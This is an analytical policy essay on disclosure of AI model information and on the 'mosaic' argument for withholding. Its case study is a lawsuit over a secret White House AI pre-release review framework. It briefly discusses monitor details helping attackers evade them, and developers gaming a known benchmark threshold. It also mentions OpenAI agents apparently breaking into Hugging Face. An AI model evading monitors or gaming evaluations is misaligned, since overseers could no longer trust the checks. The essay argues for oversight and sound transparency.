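Charnock and colleagues tried to work out, item by item, what developers should disclose about internally deployed models. Their term covers models whose work affects the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing code for the next model or testing its safety, even if the public can also use them. Outsiders cannot directly observe this internal work, so published information matters more here than for a model that anyone can test.

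The proposal covers a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's rules for employees. Most items would have one version for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted reviewers.

| Information | For the public | For regulators or trusted reviewers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is related to a released one | Yes, after a short delay | Immediately | It suggests what safety training the model had, but could reveal a new training run |
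| Scores on a few public benchmarks | With each major update, or every 90 days if sooner | The same | Sudden jumps are a warning sign, and developers already publish such scores |
| Share of computing used by internal models | A normalized or general figure | Chip-hours, and anything likely to intensify a race | It indicates how fast AI research is becoming automated, but also reveals strategy |
| What the model does | Broad kinds of task, such as coding | The specific processes it works in and how independently it acts | Outsiders can judge how bad an accident might be, but details expose the company's methods |
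| How the company trains the model to behave well | A description | More detail if needed | It rarely exposes a particular weakness |
| Monitors and other safeguards | A general or redacted account | The details, through secure channels | Someone could use the details to get past them |
| Rules for employees | A summary | Who has access, and details of audits | Outsiders can see whether the company takes the risks seriously |

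The most useful distinction here is between training and safeguards. Both fall under "safety" in a system card, and a cautious lawyer might redact them together. But an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a company trains its model to follow written principles, while a description of what a monitor misses may be all the attacker needs to evade it.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they consider valuable and fairly cheap to make:

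- What worrying behavior the company watches for, and how it plans to respond.
- How the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models.
- What safeguards it has in place.
- What proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Charnock and colleagues thought that if developers later recorded the defects these reviews uncovered, those figures might be better reserved for regulators. They left the exact boundary between the public and private versions to future research and, until then, to the companies.

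They judged most items separately, which leaves some combinations unexamined. Normalized computing figures, for instance, hide how much a company uses but not how its use is changing. If internal models took 20 percent of the computing a company used to run its models in one quarter and 40 percent in the next, the ratio of internal to outside use would rise from 1:4 to 2:3, or about 2.7 times. Neither report alone shows that change. Charnock and colleagues warned that news of a large shift toward internal use could push rivals to speed up their own automation. A single early figure would be fairly safe to publish, but normalizing does not hide the change between reports, so a developer would have to delay the second report, use wider ranges or give the figure only to regulators.

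The proposal also depends on developers telling the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that a company could understate its risks if nobody could check, but they thought the incentive to do so was weak, because published statements create a record that regulators can use later. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Charnock and colleagues are probably too optimistic about cases where a redaction creates a false impression, since the remaining text may be true.

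Developers may also want secrecy because a disclosure could embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues took this seriously and noted METR's warning that companies under pressure to publish might avoid examining their own practices too closely. A confidential report to a regulator reduces that pressure. California and New York do not permit redaction to avoid embarrassment, but a developer with a poor safeguard can still redact the evidence on cybersecurity grounds. Sometimes it will be right to, because an attacker could use a description of the weakness. Only someone who had read the full text could judge whether the redaction was necessary.

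## The White House framework for reviewing AI models: a lawsuit over full withholding

The White House has published no part of the framework that federal agencies use to review advanced AI models before release. When Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that regularly requests government records, sued for the framework, the government withheld all of it, along with 29 related records. California, by contrast, requires a developer that redacts a risk report to publish the rest.

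### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on June 2, 2026. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) noted in *New AI Executive Order* that the order followed reports of models finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. Weeks earlier, Trump had abruptly pulled a previous version after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing.

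Two parts of the order matter here, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes both. Section 3(a) tells agencies to create "a classified benchmarking process" to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. Section 3(b) tells them to agree on a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer would:

- ask the government whether its model is covered;
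- give the government exclusive access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- let selected "trusted partners" use the model before its general release.

The order attaches the word "classified" to the benchmarking but not to the framework. Agencies had 60 days to finish both.

According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, and the final order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The firm warned that companies might still find it hard to stay out. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau relied on an export-control power that it had never before used to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to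 trusted partners, whom the government did not name. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. The directive was separate from the voluntary framework, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer would probably have considered it.

### The decision not to publish

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official conceded that the framework was unclassified but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials previewed the framework the next day to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials said the framework exempted open-weight models,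 whose parameters anyone can download, but that they might extend it to cover those models.

The official's remark gave no reason for secrecy and would not be enough to refuse a FOIA request. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House also said parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a better argument, and it is a reason to withhold the tests and any passage of the framework that describes them.

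### From the request to the October letter

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under the same order. If an agency withheld anything, Protect Democracy wanted the parts that could be released separately and a Vaughn index, which lists what was withheld and why.

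Only the Cyber Director's office addressed the substance of the requests in August. In an August 17 email quoted in Protect Democracy's court declaration (2026), the office said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy appealed the next day and sued all four agencies on September 1. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

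Protect Democracy gave several reasons for the hurry. New models were going through the review every few weeks. The legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information, which GOLD EAGLE relied on, were due to lapse on September 30, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them. California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. If the court ruled a year later, the document might be released only after all of these decisions had been made.

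The Office of Science and Technology Policy responded in September with 132 pages that were almost entirely grayed out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint status report on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. The Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the letter and its Vaughn index, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages,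 withheld them all, and claimed that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. But it may not have broken that agreement. In mid-September, Protect Democracy's lawyer told Marcus that she expected to agree on "a production schedule", and an agency can meet a schedule and still claim exemptions.

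Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by November 6, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

### What the government withheld

| Records | Length | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 pages | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

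The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

To justify withholding the framework under Exemption 1, the government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The Department of Justice's guide notes that the exemption requires proper classification, but in August the official had called the framework unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, may have meant that most of it was unclassified, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. Protect Democracy also argued that officials had treated the framework as unclassified by sharing it with companies. That is weaker evidence, because companies can employ people with security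 clearances.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which would also spare it from meeting the foreseeable-harm standard. But the act protects people who share cybersecurity information, and the framework is a set of rules that the government wrote. The government would have to identify something in those seven pages that a company had supplied and explain why it could not redact only that.

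The letter cites the Exemption 5 privileges for presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice. The deliberative privilege fits a finished framework poorly, because the framework is the result of deliberation. If officials gave companies the text at the August preview instead of just describing it, the government would also have trouble arguing that the framework was an internal document, which Exemption 5 requires it to be.

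Exemption 5 fits the draft order much better. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and, according to the index, includes discussion of legal authorities between the Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. But the government also identified the draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If no other record covers it, the public's only way to learn which statute the government relies on is through a privileged draft. A court could protect the lawyers' advice and still ask whether the government could release the name of the statute.

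The messages, which are emails and one Commerce Department letter, told AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government said it withheld them because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. A customer list fits Exemption 4 well. The decision to clear a particular customer is the government's own, but disclosing it would reveal that the company was on the list.

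Even this short description supports two new inferences. The first message is dated June 25, about five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing trusted partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. And if officials chose partners from AI companies' customer lists, an organization that was not already a customer may have had no way to become a partner. The government's own justification therefore gives some support to Protect Democracy's earlier complaint that independent and open-source developers seemed to have no means of becoming partners. Neither inference identifies a partner or reveals anything about a test.

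### What a mosaic argument would have to establish

The government does not appear to have made an explicit mosaic argument. The grounds Bot Mutiny reports are direct claims of harm, confidentiality and privilege. The claim that no part could be separated for release does not imply a mosaic argument, since officials may believe that every sentence is harmful by itself.

If the government does make the argument in court, it will need a different version for each group of records.

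The secret worth protecting in the framework is presumably the classified benchmark or threshold. The government would have to identify passages that do not state the threshold but would help someone work it out, and explain what that person would combine them with. It would also have to consider what readers already know. The published order gives the 30-day limit and the role of trusted partners, and reporters have published the exemption for open-weight models. Any sentence in the framework that only repeats these facts would give readers no new information.

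There is a way to infer the threshold, but it does not depend on the framework's text. Suppose the threshold is a score somewhere between 0 and 100, and a developer can ask whether models of any strength it likes are covered. Each answer lets the developer halve the remaining range. After five answers the range is

100 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3 points.

Real developers could not do this so neatly, because they cannot produce models to order and the benchmark probably has several parts. But companies that take part will learn something about the threshold each time they get an answer, and withholding the framework from everyone else does not prevent that. If officials are worried about this inference, they have more reason to conceal which models they have designated as covered than to conceal the procedure for designating them.

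If the draft order were released, anyone could compare it with the signed order and see what the White House changed in the last nine days. Even a redacted draft would show where the changes were if officials blacked out only the passages that differed. This is a sound mosaic argument for withholding more than the lawyers' comments, because the other document needed for the comparison is known and public. But withholding the draft would protect the government's deliberations, not information that would help an attacker, and some of those deliberations are already known, such as the cut from 90 days to 30.

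Much of the danger in disclosing the partner messages doesn't depend on the mosaic effect. A trusted partner may have a powerful hacking tool weeks before anyone else, so a thief who learns the partner's name knows whom to target. Each name exposes only that partner, like the universities in *Sims*. The danger falls when the model goes on general sale, although last month's partners are probably a good guide to next month's. The government could reasonably withhold the names for some time because of the risk of theft alone.

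A complete list creates a further risk. Partners get early access partly so that they can repair their own systems, so an attacker could infer that companies missing from the list are less well protected. Suppose that a hundred companies run similar software, and that the chance of a serious unrepaired flaw is 20 percent for a partner and 80 percent for the rest. If 30 of the companies are partners, an attacker who picks one at random finds a flaw 62 percent of the time:

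0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

An attacker with the list can pick a company that is not on it and succeed 80 percent of the time. If 90 of the hundred companies are partners, the list makes a far bigger difference, raising the attacker's chance of success from 26 percent to 80. So the list is most useful to an attacker when the program has reached nearly every company.

This resembles Sentelle's reasoning about the detainees and has the same limit, because the inference requires a complete list. The government could publish the number of partners, their broad industries and the standard conditions in the messages without letting anyone make the inference. It could also name partners that agreed to be named, as long as readers could not tell how many others there were.

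The government might also use this reasoning to explain its reliance on Exemption 1. Officials would not normally put classified information in ordinary emails to companies, but they could argue that the 28 messages together reveal a classified pattern that no single message does. This argument, called classification by compilation, would justify withholding the complete set more easily than withholding every line of every message.

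### A secret test and secret rules

The best argument for secrecy applies to the test itself and does not depend on the mosaic effect. If the government published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold while leaving its dangerous abilities largely intact. The questions could also end up in training data by accident, as Shevlane and colleagues warned. A hostile government could learn which abilities worried American officials and which ones they had not thought to test.

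Protect Democracy accepted most of this and said in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds. It wanted what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture": the framework's text, the terms of participation, who takes part, and how the government decides who gets access. In a September 9 letter to Trump, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also asked him to publish the framework but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

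Universities make the same distinction as the critics when they publish the rules on who may sit an exam, who marks it and how to appeal, but keep the questions secret until the day. Knowing the rules doesn't help a student guess the questions. Similarly, a developer learns almost nothing about how to cheat from knowing how long the government may hold its model, which agency makes the decision and whether it can contest the result.

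But companies can game rules too. A developer might release a model with open weights to avoid the review, or a hostile company might arrange its ownership to meet the published criteria for a trusted partner. The first risk hardly supports secrecy, since officials told the developers about the exemption. The second is more serious, but officials could publish the general criteria and keep their background checks secret, as they do when vetting people for security clearances.

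Protect Democracy's complaint did not keep perfectly to the distinction between tests and rules. The group argued that independent evaluators could not know whether the government's review tests for the kind of failure that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, which is a question about the test. The government might answer it by listing the broad categories of risk it examines, but the list would also show what the review leaves out. Such a list is probably the hardest passage to classify as test or rule. A judge could read it privately and decide whether the public benefit of a general description justified revealing the gaps.

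The main argument for publishing the rules is the power they give officials. The government can influence which customers get a valuable model first, and a company it leaves out cannot find out why. Protect Democracy worried about favoritism and cited reports that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies donated. It offered no evidence that a donation had affected a decision under the framework, but outsiders cannot easily check without the criteria or the names, and neither can Congress if it has not seen the terms.

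The Commerce Department's small AI testing center, another source of information about the government's testing, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Because the public has fewer published results by which to judge the reviews, it would learn more from seeing the rules now than it would have a year earlier.

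The administration has been more open about the separate voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. After meeting with the signatories on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have board committees meet by January 31 to review compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The accord's terms were easier to publish because they involve no classified threshold or list of partners. But the framework must also contain similar deadlines and duties, and the government has not yet publicly explained why it could not release those and withhold the rest of the seven pages.

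## What the cases show about withholding everything

Officials and companies have used the mosaic argument, or something close to it, to protect bomb designs, lists of detainees and facts about AI models, with very different results. The table compares the main cases. Withholding "lasted" if a court allowed it or, in cases without a lawsuit, if outsiders failed to work out the secret. Neither outcome shows that the secrecy was justified.

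| Case | What someone feared or assembled | Who could assemble it | Missing piece | Did withholding last? | Did anyone judge items singly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | An atomic bomb design | Skilled physicists | Which publications to read | Not for the basic design; the reading list is still secret | Yes, for the reading list |
| *The Progressive* | How a hydrogen bomb works | A foreign weapons program | Which public accounts were right | For about six months | Yes, passage by passage |
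| CIA legal fees | A secret operation | A hostile intelligence service | Leads that nobody identified | Yes | By category |
| September 11 detainees | The course of the investigation | Al Qaeda | Which members the government had found | Yes | No |
| Deportation hearings | The course of the investigation | Terrorist groups | The same facts from other hearings | No in Michigan, yes in New Jersey | No |
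| FBI search slips | A hidden investigation | Someone making many requests | Which slip the FBI would refuse | No in 2016, yes for a narrower set in 2017 | Not in 2016 |
| GPT-4's training compute | A commercial secret | Outside researchers | Hardware and training time | Partly | No |
| Flaws found by Mythos | Attacks on unrepaired software | Anyone with a capable model | Which file to examine | Apparently, until repair | Yes |
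| White House framework | Presumably the classified threshold | The government has not said | The government has not said | So far | The index lists each record, but the government withheld them all |

Withholding worked best when one organization held the missing piece and nobody else could easily find it, as with the detainees' names and Anthropic's list of flaws, and worst when the pieces were in libraries, news reports and other people's files. Judging items one at a time does not seem to have exposed many secrets. The closest example is the two hydrogen bomb reports that someone at Los Alamos declassified by mistake, but at least one of them was dangerous by itself.

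### The argument in five premises

Anyone who wants to withhold an item because of the mosaic effect needs five premises:

1. Harm: someone could do serious harm with the complete picture.
2. Assembly: someone wants that picture and can get the other pieces.
3. Contribution: this item adds materially to those pieces.
4. Prevention: withholding this item would stop anyone from completing the picture, or at least delay them considerably.
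5. Balance: the public would lose less from the secrecy than from the harm, allowing for how likely the harm is.

People can easily confuse how much an item would help an adversary with how much withholding it would hinder them. An item may be exactly what an adversary lacks, but withholding it is useless if the adversary can get the same fact elsewhere.

Few people would dispute the premise that disclosure would cause harm when the secret is how to build a hydrogen bomb or a list of unrepaired flaws in operating systems. The government admitted that nothing disclosed in Haddad's first three deportation hearings threatened national security, so the premise failed there. The likely harm from disclosing GPT-4's parameter count was to OpenAI's lead over its competitors, and that kind of harm justifies less secrecy than a danger to the public would.

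The assembly premise is well supported in cases where someone has actually combined the pieces. The Livermore physicists did so in libraries, and Mythos turned public software fixes into working exploits. FOIA dates from a time of paper records. In a thesis described in HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argued that AI can now combine details from many separate releases into something sensitive. Her argument makes the assembly premise more plausible for nearly every record, so it doesn't help an official decide which ones to withhold. In the case of the CIA's legal fees, nobody said what an analyst would combine them with.

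How much an item contributes can depend on how many similar items are released with it. Al Qaeda could have used a complete list of detainees, but not one cleared man's name, to work out which of its members had escaped notice. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI search someone's property without telling them immediately. The government argued that adversaries could learn the pattern of these searches and adjust. The court examined the claim for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release. In a 2005 interview on WNYC Studios, Pozen agreed that this was the only FOIA case in which the government had lost a mosaic argument up to then.

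The *Progressive* case is the clearest failure of prevention. Morland's article might well have helped a weapons program, but the government could not keep the same ideas out of a library or Hansen's letter. OpenAI had no control over the satellite photographs of the site where it trained GPT-4.5. Anthropic had much more control over information about the flaws in its private list, at least until someone else found them.

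The cases contain the least evidence about how to balance the harms of disclosure against the harms of withholding. In the *Progressive* case, Warren compared the two possible mistakes, infringing press freedom and risking thermonuclear war, without estimating how likely the war was. The FBI wanted to withhold hundreds of unprotected search slips for each one that might reveal something, and Moss thought only Congress could authorize this.

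Anthropic's list of unrepaired flaws is the only item in the table that plausibly satisfies all five premises. Attackers could have used the list at once, since they had the software and the models but didn't know where the flaws were. The public needed to know how serious the problem was, which Anthropic could explain without the list. The reason for keeping each flaw secret also goes away as users install the repair.

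The White House framework is harder to test because the government has said so little about it. According to Bot Mutiny, the October letter omits both what the framework requires and which models it covers. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials also defended the secrecy by saying the document was still evolving. That may be a reason to mark it as a draft, but it is unrelated to the mosaic effect.

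### Withholding the fewest pieces

Suppose an agency holds ten facts, and a reader needs three of them, A, B and C, to work out a secret. Any two of these three reveal nothing about the secret. The agency can protect it by withholding A and releasing the other nine facts. So even if all five premises are true of the secret, they justify withholding only one of the ten facts.

The agency should withhold whichever of the three items the public needs least and outsiders are least likely to discover. If C is already in a library, withholding it would achieve nothing, so the agency has to choose between A and B.

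A second fact is worth withholding because an adversary may find the first. If an adversary has an independent 10 percent chance of discovering each withheld fact, the risk that they find all of them is 10 percent with one fact withheld, 1 percent with two and 0.1 percent with three. Withholding the second fact therefore removes 9 percentage points of risk, and withholding the third removes 0.9. Withholding the remaining seven removes less than 0.1 in total.

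Real records may contain several harmful combinations of facts. Suppose A, B and C reveal one secret, C, D and E reveal another, and B and F reveal a third. No single fact belongs to all three combinations, but withholding B and C breaks every one of them, as does withholding C and F. The agency can therefore release eight of the ten facts, choosing between B and F according to which the public needs more. Mathematicians call the smallest set that breaks every combination a minimum hitting set. A computer could check all 1,024 possible sets of ten facts instantly, but it is hard to know which combinations are harmful in the first place.

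Tatel's proposal for the detainees had something of this logic, and so did Anthropic's choice to publish totals without saying where the flaws were.

### The case for withholding everything

An agency that knows which three of the ten facts together reveal the secret can protect it by withholding any one of those three. But the agency may not know which three matter. If it withholds one of the ten at random, it still has a 70 percent chance of releasing all three. Withholding five at random reduces that chance to about 8 percent, and the agency must withhold eight to be certain of protecting the secret.

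It gets worse for the agency if adversaries already hold most of the pieces, because a single release might then complete the picture. A release also cannot be undone, whereas an agency that has wrongly withheld something can publish it next year. Together these points make the best case for blanket withholding, and a defender can attach a number to it. If each of ten items has an independent 2 percent chance of completing a harmful picture, the chance that at least one of them does so is

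1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

An official who approved ten items because each was 98 percent safe would have accepted nearly a one-in-five chance of harm. For a hundred such items, the chance would be 87 percent. Someone who reviews items one at a time can easily miss how quickly small risks add up.

But the benefits add up as well. Suppose each of ten items is worth more to the public than avoiding a 2 percent chance of the harm. Together they are worth more than avoiding a 20 percent chance, and releasing them all carries only an 18 percent risk. The total risk should therefore alarm an official only if 2 percent was already too much for one item. It would be too much for a harm like a pandemic, and the official should then withhold each item because of its own 2 percent risk.

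The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent. If all ten items would complete the same picture for the same adversary, the risks overlap, and the total risk could be little more than 2 percent.

The items are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose that two of them carry a 9 percent risk each and the other eight carry 0.25 percent each, which still averages 2 percent. Releasing everything carries a risk of about 19 percent, but withholding only the two worst reduces it to 2 percent. The case for blanket withholding therefore depends on reviewers being unable to tell the items apart. The Energy Department could tell that the Livermore reading list was especially useful, and Anthropic could distinguish a severity total from the location of a flaw. If reviewers have no idea how risky the items are, they also have no basis for the 2 percent figure. If the true figure is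 one in ten thousand, releasing all ten items carries a risk of 0.1 percent.

Secrecy can have permanent effects too. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) pointed out that businesses and investors were making irreversible commitments under rules they could not see. An agency that withholds information to keep its options open should also use the time to learn more about which facts are dangerous.

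Blanket withholding still has one advantage when a narrower refusal would itself be a clue, as with the FBI's search slips. This advantage matters much less for a risk report or a set of review rules, because readers already know that the document exists and roughly what it is about.

### Pozen's and Jaffer's objections, and the reply

Pozen thought the mosaic argument was "pretty much impossible to rebut", because the government need only say that some adversary might use the information in some unknown way. In the WNYC Studios interview, he added that this makes the argument attractive to an agency that knows its other reasons are weak. He also saw "a kind of limitless character" in the reasoning, since almost any fact can become more dangerous when combined with others. People combine facts whenever they learn something, so in his view every case is a mosaic case, and courts should not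 apply a special standard when a lawyer uses the word "mosaic".

Jaffer objected instead to the step from the mosaic effect to the mosaic argument. All information can be combined with other information, so that fact alone doesn't establish any of the five premises for a particular record. He observed that the government had also used the theory to justify collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep confidential. Since the same fact has been used to justify both withholding and collecting information, it seems to rule out very little.

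Charles Davis, a journalism professor at the University of Missouri, made the complaint about limits more bluntly. In Defense Media Network's *Government Secrecy and “Mosaic Theory”*, he said that the doctrine requires little proof from the government and instead "asks government to tell a good story". He accepted that the argument was sometimes justified and found it plausible for defense and intelligence. He worried more about its spread to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department, where he thought it had no place.

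Defenders reply, as Haynsworth did in *Marchetti*, that outsiders can't see the other pieces. Pozen, asked about this in an interview, answered that courts should defer to plausible arguments without "abdicating their review role". He was especially struck by the New Jersey ruling on deportation hearings, and asked why a court should be less able than anyone else to see a mosaic that might emerge from the hearings.

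The defenders are right about some records. Nobody outside Anthropic and the people it had told could have known that a particular file contained a serious flaw. But if the missing piece is in the agency's own files, the agency can show it to a judge in private, so this reply is a better argument for sealed evidence than for deference. When the missing piece is in an adversary's files, officials are guessing too, though their guesses are probably better informed than a judge's.

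The reply also depends on the person who withheld the record having had the broad view. A CIA director who signs an affidavit may have it. But Schulhofer cites a 1997 estimate that two million government employees and another million employees of contractors had the authority to make classification decisions. Most of them must have seen only a small part of the relevant information.

The critics overstate their case in one respect, because a mosaic argument is impossible to rebut only if the government refuses to identify the pieces. Once Sentelle explained how al Qaeda would use a complete list of detainees, Tatel could show that the list would omit people whom the government had merely questioned. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can be checked in the same way. If a court required an agency to give evidence for each of the five premises, under seal if necessary, that would address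 most of Pozen's complaint. The balance premise would supply the limit that he and Davis found missing.

The government's high success rate is also weaker evidence against the argument than it looks because, as Pozen acknowledged, the government usually wins national security cases whether or not it mentions a mosaic.

### What overseers lose

Journalists, auditors and legislators also work by combining fragments. Protect Democracy built its case against the framework from the published order, press reports about closed meetings and a news story that OpenAI had agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners vetted by the government. No single item showed how far the government's role had grown. Shapiro used a search slip that looked like clerical waste to expose the gaps in the FBI's account of its "mosaic" files.

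Blanket withholding may well hurt overseers more than adversaries, because adversaries have other ways to get information. A foreign intelligence service can steal documents, and a rival company can hire the people who wrote them. Suppose an adversary has a 50 percent chance of getting each withheld fact, a watchdog has a 5 percent chance, and the chances are independent. If both need the same three facts, the table shows how likely each is to get all three.

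| Facts withheld | Adversary gets all three | Watchdog gets all three |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 5% |
| Two | 25% | 0.25% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.0125% |

Going from one withheld fact to three cuts the adversary's chance by a factor of 4 and the watchdog's by a factor of 400. The numbers are invented, but the watchdog's chance falls by more whenever the adversary is better at getting secrets. This is another reason to withhold as few facts as possible, and to choose facts that an attacker needs and an overseer does not. The location of an unrepaired flaw is such a fact, but the proportion of flaws that remain unrepaired is not, because it is of little use to an attacker and a good deal of use to an overseer.

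Withholding information does more harm when the organization that holds it also has a reason to mislead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares AI developers with energy companies, whose own researchers modeled global warming well while the companies stressed uncertainty in public. Outsiders could not use the internal findings to correct the companies because they had never seen them. The comparison is only partial, since AI developers have published some alarming results about their own models.

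In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should often favor disclosure to the public over disclosure to officials alone, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology and governments have limited resources. AI developers were giving the public little information. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models in use. Those scores are old for this field, and some developers now publish much more about risk.

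Outside research can also protect people beyond the company whose model is studied. Bommasani and colleagues noted that a method of getting past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models. If an evaluator is allowed to report the method only to the developer that invited it, the other developers may leave the same weakness unfixed.

### Redaction, rounding, delay and tiered access

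Each of the usual alternatives to blanket withholding acts on one of the first three premises.

Item-by-item redaction reduces a disclosure's contribution to the mosaic by removing the piece that would add most. Bommasani and colleagues offered a sensible rule for choosing what to remove. A developer can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. It should handle concrete vulnerabilities more carefully and warn the people who can fix them before telling everyone else. The condition about other models matters because the first announcement of a new ability may encourage attackers, even if the announcement gives only general details.

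They also wrote that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. They were right if they meant that secrecy is no substitute for repairing a flaw. But secrecy can help, because hiding a flaw for a few weeks gives its owner time to repair it.

For trade secrets, their test was whether competitors already know the information. If they do, publishing it does the developer little harm and benefits the public. This applies the prevention premise to business. A developer can only guess at what its rivals know, but it can check whether someone has published a good estimate. It should also check the facts in combination, because several rivals may each know one fact while none of them knows every fact.

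Rounding a figure reduces what it adds to the mosaic while leaving overseers a number they can use. But readers can combine rounded figures too. Suppose a developer reports in one document that its monitor misses fewer than 10 percent of test attacks, and in another that it misses more than one in fifteen. Together, these figures put the rate between 6.7 and 10 percent. Whoever rounds a figure should compare it with those the developer has already published.

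Delaying disclosure works when the information will eventually stop being dangerous to publish, as with a software flaw once users have installed the fix. A recipe for a dangerous pathogen might stay dangerous for decades, so a fixed delay would only postpone the harm. The public's need for information can also fade, as Protect Democracy argued about the framework. Delay is therefore a good compromise only if the danger passes before the public's need does.

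Tiered access acts on assembly by limiting who gets the pieces. Bommasani and colleagues thought developers could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided that the government protected it well. That condition becomes harder to meet as more people gain access. If each of twenty readers has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak is

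1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

which is about the same risk as in the example of the ten releases. A small group of reviewers is safer, though it also has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

How well tiered access serves oversight depends on who is in the inner tier. The White House already uses a form of it for the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. These companies can see the rules, and they have the most to gain from gaming them. Independent evaluators and the public, who might notice if the rules were weak or unfair, have not received even a summary.
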